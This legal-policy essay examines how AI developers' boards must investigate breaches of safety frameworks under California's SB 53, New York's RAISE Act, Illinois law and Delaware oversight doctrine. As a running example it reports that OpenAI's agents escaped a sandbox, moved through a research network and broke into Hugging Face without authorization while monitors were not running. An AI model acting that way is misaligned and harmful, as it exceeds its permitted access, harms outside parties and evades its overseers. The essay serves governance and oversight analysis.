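New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring it close to California's act. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, available from the New York State Senate, contains nearly the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's and the same duty to publish and follow a framework. Its penalties are higher than California's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

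The biggest difference between New York's and California's rules is when the reporting period begins. New York gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. California counts from the discovery of the incident, so a developer that is slow to conclude that one has occurred may gain time. In New York, a developer that has the relevant facts cannot delay the deadline by declining to draw that conclusion. New York's test is close to the standard of reasonable suspicion, but it applies to what the company knows, and it requires a report to the state rather than an inquiry by the board.

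A short reporting deadline also forces a company to look into possible incidents quickly. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, advises developers to make sure their staff can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet the deadline. In effect, that calls for a preliminary inquiry within three days. But employees would conduct it, and they would ask whether the event is reportable, not whether someone broke the framework.

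New York has no equivalent of California's internal channel. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), written before the governor signed the amendments, listed whistleblower protection as something only California's act had. New York does give its Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, which California's agency lacks. The department might be able to use it to require developers to report suspected breaches to their boards.

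Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet. The act requires an internal reporting process like California's, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Those duties begin on 1 January 2027.

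From 1 January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act and assess their internal controls. The act requires developers to follow their frameworks, so the audit should cover breaches of them. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe each deviation and recommend improvements (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state.

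Of the provisions in the three laws, the audit requirement comes closest to ordering an investigation into whether a company has broken its framework. The audit happens whether or not anyone suspects a breach, so it could catch a skipped test that no one had noticed. But the law requires the company to hire an auditor rather than requiring its board to investigate, and an annual audit could find a breach a year late. In the Hugging Face case, an auditor who arrived in December would have found the June alert five months too late to help anyone.

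### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

A large developer must follow its framework, so a promise to investigate can become a legal duty once the company includes it in that framework. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to "appropriately investigate" possible noncompliance. If that document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, as the company's critics assume, California could seek a penalty for failing to investigate, separate from any penalty for the original breach.

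The promise has weaknesses as a basis for a board's duty. OpenAI made it as a company and did not assign the work to its Safety and Security Committee. The word "appropriately" leaves room for a very short inquiry. The promise does not address breaches that nobody has noticed. OpenAI is also rewriting the document, so the wording may change.

Anthropic focuses more on informing the board, but its directors get prompt notice of a report only after someone has confirmed it. If the Responsible Scaling Officer investigates a report and wrongly finds no breach, the directors may first learn of it in a quarterly update that describes the matter as closed.

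Because the state can enforce these promises, a developer that commits its board to investigating every suspected breach takes on a legal duty, while a competitor with a vaguer framework takes on very little. Many frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect, and the new penalties give companies another reason to keep them that way. State standards like those the governor's panel proposes would reduce that incentive, because a company could not avoid them by writing a vaguer framework.

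OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General announced concessions under which "safety will be prioritized". One of them gives Zico Kolter the right to attend the operating company's board meetings, but that right does not oblige anyone to start an inquiry.

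The provisions that bear most directly on a board fall into three groups:

| Provision | Kind of duty | Who must act | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery | Report to the state | The company | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53: send summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Report to the state | The company | 1 January 2026 |
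| SB 53: share employees' reports and the responses every quarter | Inform directors | The company | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act: report incidents within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | Report to the state | The company | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: summarize employees' reports every quarter | Inform directors | The company | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: annual audit of compliance | Investigate | An outside auditor | 1 January 2028 |
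| Anthropic's policy: quarterly updates, and prompt notice of proven breaches with a material safety risk | Inform directors | The company | Version of 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI's framework: "appropriately investigate" possible noncompliance | Investigate | The company | Version of April 2025 |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A board that wants to investigate every breach needs to know what its framework requires. In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore the law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework.

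*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over OpenAI's framework, which requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

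OpenAI also said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

That last argument is a good one, because a rule does little to constrain a release if the company can settle the rule's meaning in the same document that announces the product. California might argue that such a clarification is a material change to the framework, which the company would have to publish and justify. But OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, because the safeguards in question protect against a model that acts against its developer, and a model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities to do so.

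The two sides disagreed about the model as well as the wording. OpenAI said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable proxies. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. So even on OpenAI's reading of the clause, whether there was a breach would depend on an ability that nobody yet knew how to measure definitively.

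The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary.

If a board's duty to investigate began only when directors actually knew of a breach, OpenAI's directors could have read the allegation in Fortune and still sincerely said they knew of no breach, because management read the clause differently. The Safety Advisory Group could not have given them a fully independent answer, because it had taken part in the disputed judgment and also oversees adherence to the framework. But the directors could have asked when OpenAI adopted its reading of the clause and who approved it. The company's account would be much easier to believe if staff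 had written that reading down before they knew the model's risk rating than if they had found the ambiguity afterwards. A safety committee could probably learn this by reading emails and minutes for a few days, without first deciding what the clause means.

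## First view: directors must act on what they know

Under Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, directors who know of a serious warning sign must respond to it, even without proof of a breach. But a court will hold them liable for failing to respond only if they acted in bad faith, which here means they knew they were not doing their job. A director who misjudges a warning or handles it clumsily is generally not liable.

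On the first view, a board must investigate once it has notice of serious misconduct. In *Brewer v. Turner* (McCormick, 2025), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about company law, quoted an earlier ruling that a claim would survive a motion to dismiss if a board "had notice of serious misconduct and simply failed to investigate". In the example of the night alert, the directors therefore have no duty to investigate until somebody tells them about it, unless they never set up any way of hearing about such things.

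### The case for a lenient rule

Courts judge directors after something has gone wrong, when somebody has already picked the one memo that mattered out of thousands. A judge can hardly help reading that memo in light of the disaster, an effect psychologists have confirmed in experiments. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), Justice Morgan Zurn quoted an earlier court's view that it is "almost impossible" to tell in hindsight whether directors weighed a risk properly. The alert of 27 June looks ominous now because everyone knows about Hugging Face, but it came from a hacking test in which some scanning was normal.

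A strict rule might also drive good directors away. Chancellor William Allen argued in the 1996 *Caremark* case that qualified people are more willing to serve when liability is hard to establish. Few people both understand frontier models and have no stake in a developer, and a professor might refuse a seat on a safety committee if she could lose her house over one careless month. The danger is smaller than it sounds. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira 2024) cites a study that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies paid out of their own pockets. But those directors served under lenient rules, so the figure does not show how many would pay, or decline to serve, under a strict one.

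Directors also have limited time and can't investigate every rumor. Boeing's shareholders filled 95 pages with problems that managers had reported to the board and its committees over three years, and treated nearly every report as a red flag. Boeing's side answered that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Zurn also warned that the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". If directors became liable for whatever appeared in their briefing papers, managers would have a reason to keep the papers short. That would be especially harmful at an AI developer, because its directors depend on staff for nearly everything they know about a model's behavior.

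The leniency covers only the directors' personal liability. A regulator can still punish the company, and a good board will investigate many things that no court would punish it for ignoring.

### From price-fixing to ice cream

The duty was very weak at first. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), shareholders sued the directors of an equipment manufacturer whose employees had fixed prices with competitors. There was no evidence that the directors knew. The Delaware Supreme Court held that, until something gives them cause for suspicion, directors may trust their employees and need not operate "a corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing.

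*Caremark* added a duty to set up a source of information. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after the government accused it of illegally rewarding doctors for referring patients. Allen only had to decide whether to approve a settlement between the shareholders and the directors, and he thought the claims against the directors were weak. But he wrote that a board must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing possible lawbreaking to the board's attention, rather than wait for bad news, though only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make directors liable.

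The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit against the directors because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had failed. The court also classed bad-faith failures of oversight as breaches of the duty of loyalty, which matters because a Delaware company can exempt its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

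Under *Stone*, shareholders can claim either that directors utterly failed to set up a reporting system or that they had one and consciously ignored red flags. (A related claim, named after the mining company Massey, covers directors who knowingly seek profit by breaking the law.) For years courts dismissed nearly all of these claims, because shareholders could rarely show what directors had known.

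*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first kind of claim much more useful. Blue Bell made only ice cream. Tests at its plants had found listeria, a dangerous bacterium. Managers knew, but the results never reached the board. Three people died in the outbreak that followed. The lower court dismissed the shareholders' claim because they had no evidence linking the directors to the contamination. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that if the directors of a company that sells only food never discuss food safety, they are probably not trying in good faith to oversee it.

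In 2021 Zurn, then a vice chancellor, applied similar reasoning to Boeing, whose 737 MAX had crashed twice, killing 346 people. According to the complaint, the board had no proper means of monitoring aircraft safety before the first crash, and afterwards it treated the crash mostly as a public-relations problem. Zurn let the shareholders' suit proceed on both grounds. The parties settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety.

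Two years later the Court of Chancery held that officers owe the duty too, within the areas they manage. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused its head of human resources of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. The suit eventually failed because the directors, once they knew about the problem, had hired outside consultants, revised the company's policies and set up new training. Their efforts did not have to succeed, since the court considered whether they had genuinely tried, as Shapira explains.

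### How courts infer bad faith

Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, since the company suffered the loss. Normally the board decides whether a company sues. To take over that decision, the shareholders must allege specific facts showing that at least half of the directors cannot judge the matter impartially, usually because those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The shareholders must do this before they can question anyone under oath, so they gather facts mainly through their right to inspect company records, which gave the shareholders in the first Boeing case some 630,000 pages.

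*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the elements of a red-flag claim. The directors must actually have seen a warning that showed a clear need to act, pointed to misconduct similar to what later harmed the company, and concerned more than routine business risk. Shareholders must then show that the directors consciously failed to respond.

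Directors seldom write down that they have decided to ignore a problem, so judges infer bad faith from outward signs. Those that Shapira collects include the following:

- **A central risk.** The risk is obviously vital to the business, the company has itself described it as vital, or it could ruin the company's reputation.
- **Empty minutes.** The board's records show no discussion of the risk, or discussion only for show.
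- **Specific warnings.** Directors heard about a concrete problem inside the company. A briefing on the general possibility of cyberattacks would not count.
- **Widespread misconduct.** The problem was so common, or regulators had acted on it so often, that directors could hardly have missed it.
- **Official findings.** An investigation found wrongdoing. A settlement in which the company admits nothing counts for less.
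- **No follow-up.** The directors of one drug distributor hired a law firm to look into possible violations, and the minutes of later years never mention what it found.
- **A worsening record.** Safety violations at Massey's mines rose after the directors learned about them.
- **A clear legal duty.** Nobody could reasonably have thought the conduct lawful.

A frontier developer would struggle to deny that severe risks are central to its business, because it has published a safety framework about them. In the McDonald's case, the judge wrote that the court did not have to infer that harassment was a critical risk, because "[t]he company said it" when it publicly stressed the importance of a respectful workplace.

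### A bank's delay and four missing bolts

The most demanding recent ruling for directors is McCormick's. Regions Bank charged overdraft fees on purchases that customers had enough money to cover when the bank approved them. In November 2019 the board's audit committee received a draft complaint from Jeffrey Lee, the bank's former deputy general counsel. Lee wrote that the fees were illegal and that executives would not stop them until they found a way to replace the revenue. The bank settled with Lee and hired a law firm, which reported in December. The fees continued until July 2021, and the bank later paid $191 million under a federal regulator's order.

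The directors argued that they had responded, if slowly. McCormick answered that hiring a lawyer is good but does not by itself rule out bad faith, and that people sometimes delay on purpose. She let the claim proceed against the directors who were serving when Lee's complaint arrived, but dismissed it against those who had already left, because they could not have ignored a warning they never saw. At this stage a judge must draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favor, so McCormick has not found that anyone acted in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear an early appeal, according to Casemine's *Strict Limits on Interlocutory Appeals from Caremark Demand‑Futility Rulings*.

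Boards that were visibly working on a problem have done better in court. In 2024 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that directors of TransUnion, a credit bureau, had let the company disobey a regulator's order. The court distinguished between "imperfect compliance and purposeful lawbreaking", a phrase Zurn has since quoted. MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!*, a law firm's guide to the risks directors face, draws a warning from the case that boards overseeing AI may still be liable if they set up a reporting system but never follow up on what it reports.

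The second Boeing suit concerned a door plug that blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet in January 2024. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and never replaced them. By then Boeing's board was discussing safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Directors had read that workers kept wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that two years of effort had brought no meaningful improvement. In August 2026 Zurn held that these reports were not a red flag, because managers were working on the problem and had not reported any need for the board to step in. She also set aside accounts of retaliation against whistleblowers, because the shareholders had not alleged that the board knew of them.

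Yim and colleagues, of the law firm Fried Frank, think the decision signals a return to a narrower view of liability after several years in which more claims survived. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) treats it as a restatement of long-standing law. Claims can still survive this stage. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery let one over sexual misconduct go ahead, as Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) reported.

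The Regions and Boeing decisions are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. The Regions directors had allegedly learned that a particular practice was illegal and let it continue because it made money. Boeing's directors had learned of many problems that managers said they were fixing. Courts tend to favor directors who keep asking questions, even if the answers do not improve. The legal risk to an AI developer's directors therefore depends heavily on how a warning is worded. Directors who are told "Our monitoring has gaps and we are closing them" probably face little risk. It would be much more dangerous for them to ignore "We are testing without the monitoring that our framework requires, and we will continue until the release."

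### Is breaking a safety policy breaking the law?

The second message is this dangerous only if breaking the framework is more than a bad business decision. Delaware courts allow directors to take business risks, even foolish ones, but not to knowingly let the company break the law.

In 2020 hackers tampered with SolarWinds' software and used it to get into its customers' networks, including those of federal agencies. The board had not met to discuss cybersecurity in the 26 months before the attack, although it had assigned the subject to a committee. The Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was critical to SolarWinds, but in 2022 it dismissed the shareholders' claim against the directors because outside criminals had done the damage, the company had not broken any cybersecurity law, and how hard to guard against criminals is a business judgment. In a similar case about Marriott,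 the court gave little weight to failures to meet cybersecurity standards that were not legally binding.

A purely voluntary safety framework looks much like those standards. If no law requires a developer to follow its framework, skipping the four-day test only breaks a promise. Shareholders could still argue that the breach was a red flag, because the definition Zurn used also covers warnings that a company is "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". But as of the SolarWinds decision, no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk, though the judge could imagine liability in an extreme case.

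Under California's SB 53, a large developer that skips a test its framework requires has broken the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A director who hears of the skipped test and does nothing has ignored lawbreaking, which is the kind of failure that Delaware courts take most seriously. Stanford Law School recommends that companies' lawyers present the safety of self-improving AI to directors as a compliance and safety issue rather than a business risk. Directors who have read such advice would find it harder to claim later that they made an ordinary business decision.

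The statute helps shareholders only where the framework is clear. In TransUnion, the court required legal violations "so obvious and material that disregarding them amounts to bad faith". A missed four-day test is obvious, although a court might ask whether it was material. Any violation in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would not be obvious, since directors could honestly have believed that OpenAI's reading of the clause was correct.

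Directors probably cannot treat the penalty as a cost of doing business. Shapira distinguishes laws that forbid conduct from laws that in effect put a price on it, such as the parking fines that a delivery company accepts in order to deliver on time. A court would probably regard SB 53 as a prohibition, because it orders companies to comply with their frameworks and exists to prevent catastrophes, even though $1 million may look like a parking fine to a developer with billions in revenue.

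A more basic obstacle for shareholders is that they are suing over a loss to the company, and a skipped test that leads to no accident, fine or scandal costs the company nothing. They therefore can't use Delaware's rule to hold directors liable for most breaches that cause no incident. The rule may still lead directors to investigate these breaches, because a breach they ignored would be key evidence against them if an accident followed.

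No court appears to have made a final ruling that applies the doctrine to AI safety. The AI suits that shareholders brought in 2026 seem to concern other issues. One, against Adobe's directors, followed claims that the company had violated authors' copyrights (The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit*, 2026). Another, against Microsoft's board, resembles earlier complaints about what the company told investors about its AI strategy and products (The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit, Silent AI, and D&O Exposure*, 2026). Oversight claims rarely reach a final ruling on any subject. A case against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, and a post on Columbia Law School's blog notes that it was perhaps the first oversight case against a public company's director to get that far. The parties settled on the second day.

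### What OpenAI's directors would have to have known

If shareholders of OpenAI's operating company sued its directors over the Hugging Face intrusion, they would have to show which directors saw each warning sign. On the public record, they could not name any director who saw one, since none of the signs is known to have gone higher than the leaders who handled the July outage. The directors would be in the same position as the Regions directors who retired before Lee's complaint arrived. The nonprofit has no shareholders, so a claim against its directors, including the members of the Safety and Security Committee, would more likely come from Delaware's attorney general.

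The emails from worried employees offer a better starting point. Sam Altman was both a director and chief executive when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. If he was one of the executives who received the emails, at least one director knew of the employees' complaint. But the claimants would need to implicate half the board. In the Regions case, McCormick inferred that the whole board had heard of Lee's complaint, but she knew that its audit committee had received a copy. No committee of OpenAI's directors is reported to have received the emails. As reported, the emails also described weak monitoring and did not identify an illegal practice, so they are more like the updates Boeing's board received than like Lee's complaint.

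The case could be very different if the chair of the safety committee had received a note on 28 June reporting that agents had used a shared server to move through the research network, that staff had let the test continue, and that this violated a named rule in the published framework. The note would be specific, describe conduct similar to the conduct in July, and, under SB 53, allege a violation of law. If the committee then did nothing for two weeks, a court might well infer bad faith. But if the chair asked for a full report on 28 June and received it on 14 July, just after the intrusion, the claim would probably fail because the committee had tried to respond.

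It helped SolarWinds' directors that outsiders had attacked their company. OpenAI's directors could not make the same argument, because OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face. Shapira observes that courts are more willing to blame directors when the wrongdoing begins inside the company. Whether a model's unauthorized break-in counts as lawbreaking by its developer is a separate and difficult question, since nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

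The officers may be more exposed than the directors because they knew more. Under the McDonald's ruling, an executive in charge of security must report serious red flags to the board. The executives who answered the employees' emails would have to explain what they told the directors, and why. Claimants would still have to prove bad faith, and the leaders who handled the July outage would have a good defense if, as OpenAI says, they did not know about the message board.

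### Does the rule reward ignorance?

If directors are liable only for ignoring what they know, they have a reason to know less. In June 2026, one safety committee chair might have asked to see every case in which an agent gets out of its sandbox, while another might have accepted a quarterly summary. Only the first would have known about the June alert before the intrusion, so only that chair could later be accused of ignoring it. A rule meant to encourage oversight would have put the more careful director at greater risk.

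Defenders of the rule reply that the first kind of claim, for having no reporting system, addresses this objection. Shapira argues that the claim's main purpose is to combat willful blindness. Since *Marchand*, directors who hear nothing about a central risk cannot rely on their ignorance, because a court may treat minutes that don't mention the risk as evidence against them. Courts have also given shareholders wider access to internal messages, which makes it riskier for directors to deliberately avoid bad news.

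This reply works well against a board like Blue Bell's, which had no system for food safety, but less well against a board whose system is incomplete. OpenAI had a committee of directors, a management group that reviewed safeguards, and a written framework, but it seems to have lacked a rule requiring that the directors be told of a sandbox escape. A court would probably call that a flawed system, and the SolarWinds directors avoided liability even though their committee had failed to bring its concerns to the full board.

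Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a way to narrow the gap without giving up the bad-faith standard. Directors who learn that the company's monitoring is missing things should treat that as a red flag, even if they know of no particular misconduct. Matera is writing about companies that use AI to watch for fraud and other violations, but the same reasoning applies to a developer that monitors its own models. Directors would have had to ask why OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on its cyber evaluations, but only if someone had told them.

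## Second view: reasonable suspicion should be enough

On the second view, a company must investigate a possible breach as soon as it has facts that would make a reasonable person suspect one. Lawyers call this an objective test because it does not depend on what anyone at the company actually suspected. Delaware's rule is mostly subjective, since directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith.

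The best argument for an objective test is that it removes the incentive Delaware's rule gives directors to stay ignorant. An alert showing that an agent has escaped its sandbox may be grounds for suspicion as soon as it sounds, and if it is, the company must investigate, however little its directors have asked to see. The test also means that nobody has to prove later what a director was thinking.

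A reasonable-suspicion test works only if it applies to people who have the facts. If it applied only to directors, a committee chair who asked few questions would still have no grounds for suspicion. Existing laws mostly put the duty on someone close to the facts, such as an auditor or a bank, and some also set out how to escalate the matter. Such laws are common. A toaster manufacturer, for example, must tell the US consumer product regulator when it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a defect in its toasters could create a substantial hazard.

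### Auditors and lawyers

Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act applies to the accounting firms that audit companies with publicly traded shares. Under the U.S. Code's *Audit requirements*, every such audit must include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting certain illegal acts, so an auditor cannot simply wait for someone to confess. Its further duties begin when it becomes aware of information indicating that an illegal act "has or may have occurred", whether or not the act seems to have a material effect on the accounts, as JD Supra's *Understand the Auditor's Reporting Provision* explains. The procedure then runs as follows:

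1. The auditor determines whether it is likely that somebody broke the law and, if so, how that could affect the company's accounts.
2. It tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee, a committee of directors, is adequately informed, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, and neither management nor the board has put things right in good time, the auditor considers whether that failure would justify departing from its standard report or resigning. If so, it must report its conclusions directly to the board.
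4. The board has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, according to the U.S. Code (2019).
5. If the auditor does not receive a copy of that notice in time, it has one more business day to send the SEC its own report, even if it resigns. FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool Against Accounting Firms Has Important Consequences* adds that an auditor who fails to do this may face civil penalties.

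The words "may have" set a low bar for starting an inquiry, and FindLaw reports that a federal district court read the trigger that way. The bar for involving the regulator is much higher. Directors on the audit committee become involved between those two points, early enough to address the problem before the company has to disclose it to anyone.

Skipping the four-day test would be an illegal act for a developer that SB 53 covers, so an auditor who learned of it would have to take at least the first step. But a financial auditor rarely has reason to read a model's access log. The auditor might also consider the penalty clearly inconsequential, and then might not tell the audit committee. A version of Section 10A for AI safety would have to measure importance by the harm that the skipped test could have helped to prevent, rather than by the effect on the accounts, as Section 10A does.

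After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress told the SEC to write a comparable rule for the lawyers who represent public companies before it. That rule, Part 205, requires a lawyer to report "credible evidence" of a material violation of securities law, a breach of fiduciary duty or something similar. It defines credible evidence as evidence that would make it unreasonable for "a prudent and competent attorney not to conclude" that a violation is reasonably likely. A lawyer has no duty to report if competent lawyers could fairly disagree about that. The test is therefore harder to meet than section 10A's "may have occurred", though still well short of proof. The SEC explained in its commentary that "reasonably likely" means more than a mere possibility but need not mean more likely than not.

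A lawyer with such evidence reports it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must then inquire into it, according to GlobalCapital's *Derivatives, Issuers & Counsel*. If the company does not respond appropriately, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of outside directors, or the full board. The SEC took this sequence from the statute. A lawyer who reasonably thinks that telling the executives would be futile can go straight to the directors. A similar route could have helped the two OpenAI employees who reportedly emailed executives about weak monitoring, but the rule covers only lawyers.

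A company can also satisfy the lawyer by having another lawyer review the evidence, with the consent of the board or one of its committees. Under the *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2020) in the Code of Federal Regulations, the matter can end there if the reviewing lawyer advises that the company has a "colorable defense", which roughly means an argument that a lawyer could honestly make. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's reading of its own framework would probably have qualified. This standard is sensible for deciding whether a company may defend itself in court, but a safety committee needs to know whether the model should have had the safeguards, which a colorable defense does not establish.

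Part 205 also lets a board set up a committee of directors in advance to receive lawyers' reports. When a report arrives, the committee must decide whether an investigation is necessary, and start one if it is. A safety committee could easily do the same with reports about the safety framework.

### Contractors and banks

Clause 52.203-13 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires companies with larger US government contracts to disclose "credible evidence" that one of their managers, employees, agents or subcontractors has committed certain federal crimes, such as fraud or bribery, or has violated the civil False Claims Act in connection with the contract. The company must send the disclosure to the agency's inspector general, with a copy to the official in charge of the contract. The disclosure must be "timely", but the clause doesn't set a number of days. The government can bar a contractor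 from future work if one of its principals, such as a director or senior manager, knowingly fails to disclose.

The officials who drafted this rule originally proposed "reasonable grounds to believe" as the trigger. In 2008, after discussions with industry, they changed it to "credible evidence", explaining that this higher standard would give contractors time for a preliminary examination before deciding whether to disclose. The rule therefore allows for a short inquiry, although the clause doesn't use that word. The change also suggests that drafters who want a lower threshold have to offer companies something in return, such as time to check or a less burdensome first step.

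US banks face a lower threshold. A bank must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. It must also report a transaction that makes no sense for that customer if, after examining the available facts, it can find no reasonable explanation. The bank has 30 days to file after first detecting the relevant facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The report goes to the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Federal banking regulators also require management to promptly notify the board, or a committee of directors, of the filing.

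Bank directors therefore hear about the suspicions the bank reported, but need not hear about those that staff examined and dropped. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have remained one of the dropped cases.

British law makes individuals responsible for reporting suspected money laundering. Under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank clerk, accountant or other person working in a regulated business commits a crime if they know or suspect that someone is laundering money, or have "reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting" it, and do not report it as soon as practicable. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The report usually goes to an officer whom the firm has nominated. The threshold for suspicion is low. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), which concerned an earlier money-laundering statute, the Court of Appeal said that suspecting something means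 thinking there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that it is true.

The words "reasonable grounds" mean that an employee can commit this crime without suspecting anything. Parliament softened this with a defense for employees who did not suspect and whose employer had never given them the required training. An AI developer's rule should probably include a similar defense. If nobody had told the staff on call in June what it might mean for agents in separate tests to write to one another, the company would deserve most of the blame for their missing its significance.

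### Three thresholds for one allegation

The rules on research misconduct in US universities, Part 93 of the federal public health regulations, do the most to separate investigating an allegation from judging it. They cover research that the Public Health Service supports, including the work of the National Institutes of Health. The eCFR's *Responsibilities of Institutions* requires institutions to respond to each allegation in a thorough, competent and objective way. They do so in stages, and each stage requires more evidence than the last.

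An allegation can arrive by any means of communication. A university official first checks whether it concerns misconduct, which the Office of Research Integrity (2025), the federal office that oversees the system, summarizes as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and not honest error or differences of opinion. The official also checks that the rules cover the research and that the allegation is credible and specific enough "that potential evidence of research misconduct may be identified" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Institutional assessment*). If the allegation meets all these conditions, the university must hold an inquiry. If the official decides that it does not, he or she must record the reasons in enough detail for the federal office to review them later. The one-line note the engineer wrote when closing the night alert would not have been detailed enough.

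The inquiry is a first look at the evidence to decide whether an investigation is warranted, and it should normally take no more than 90 days. The university must investigate if there is a reasonable basis for concluding that the allegation describes misconduct and the early fact-finding indicates that the allegation "may have substance". The investigation should begin within 30 days of that decision and finish within 180. The university can make a finding of misconduct only at this stage. A finding requires proof that misconduct more likely than not occurred, that it departed significantly from accepted practice, and that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

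Much of the resistance to a low threshold comes from fear of what will happen once it is met. Under the research rules, very little happens at first, so the threshold can be low. Universities must also secure the relevant records by the time they notify the accused researcher or start the inquiry, whichever comes first. Securing records would matter at least as much in an AI laboratory, where engineers may wipe a compromised machine to get it working again. OpenAI took its compromised server offline on 5 July and says it preserved the storage. That must have helped it later to reconstruct what its agents had done.

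However, the timetable would be too slow for an AI developer. A university that uses the full length of each period takes about ten months to reach a finding, while OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks after the June alert. The process also starts only when somebody makes an allegation, so an alert that everyone considers harmless would not trigger it.

The six regimes compare as follows:

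| Regime | Trigger | Whose knowledge counts | Deadline | When directors hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A | Information that an illegal act "has or may have occurred" | The auditor's | As soon as practicable; one business day for the board's notice to the SEC | Audit committee early on; full board if a material problem persists |
| Part 205 | "Credible evidence" of a material violation | The lawyer's | A reasonable time for the company to respond | When executives fail to respond appropriately, or at once if telling them would be futile |
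| FAR 52.203-13 | "Credible evidence" of certain crimes or false claims | The contractor's | "Timely" | Not specified |
| Suspicious activity reports | The bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" | The bank's | 30 days, or 60 without a suspect | Promptly after filing |
| Section 330 | Knowledge, suspicion or reasonable grounds for either | The individual employee's | As soon as practicable | Not specified |
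| Part 93 | A credible and specific allegation | The institution's | Normally 90 days for an inquiry and 180 for an investigation | Not specified |

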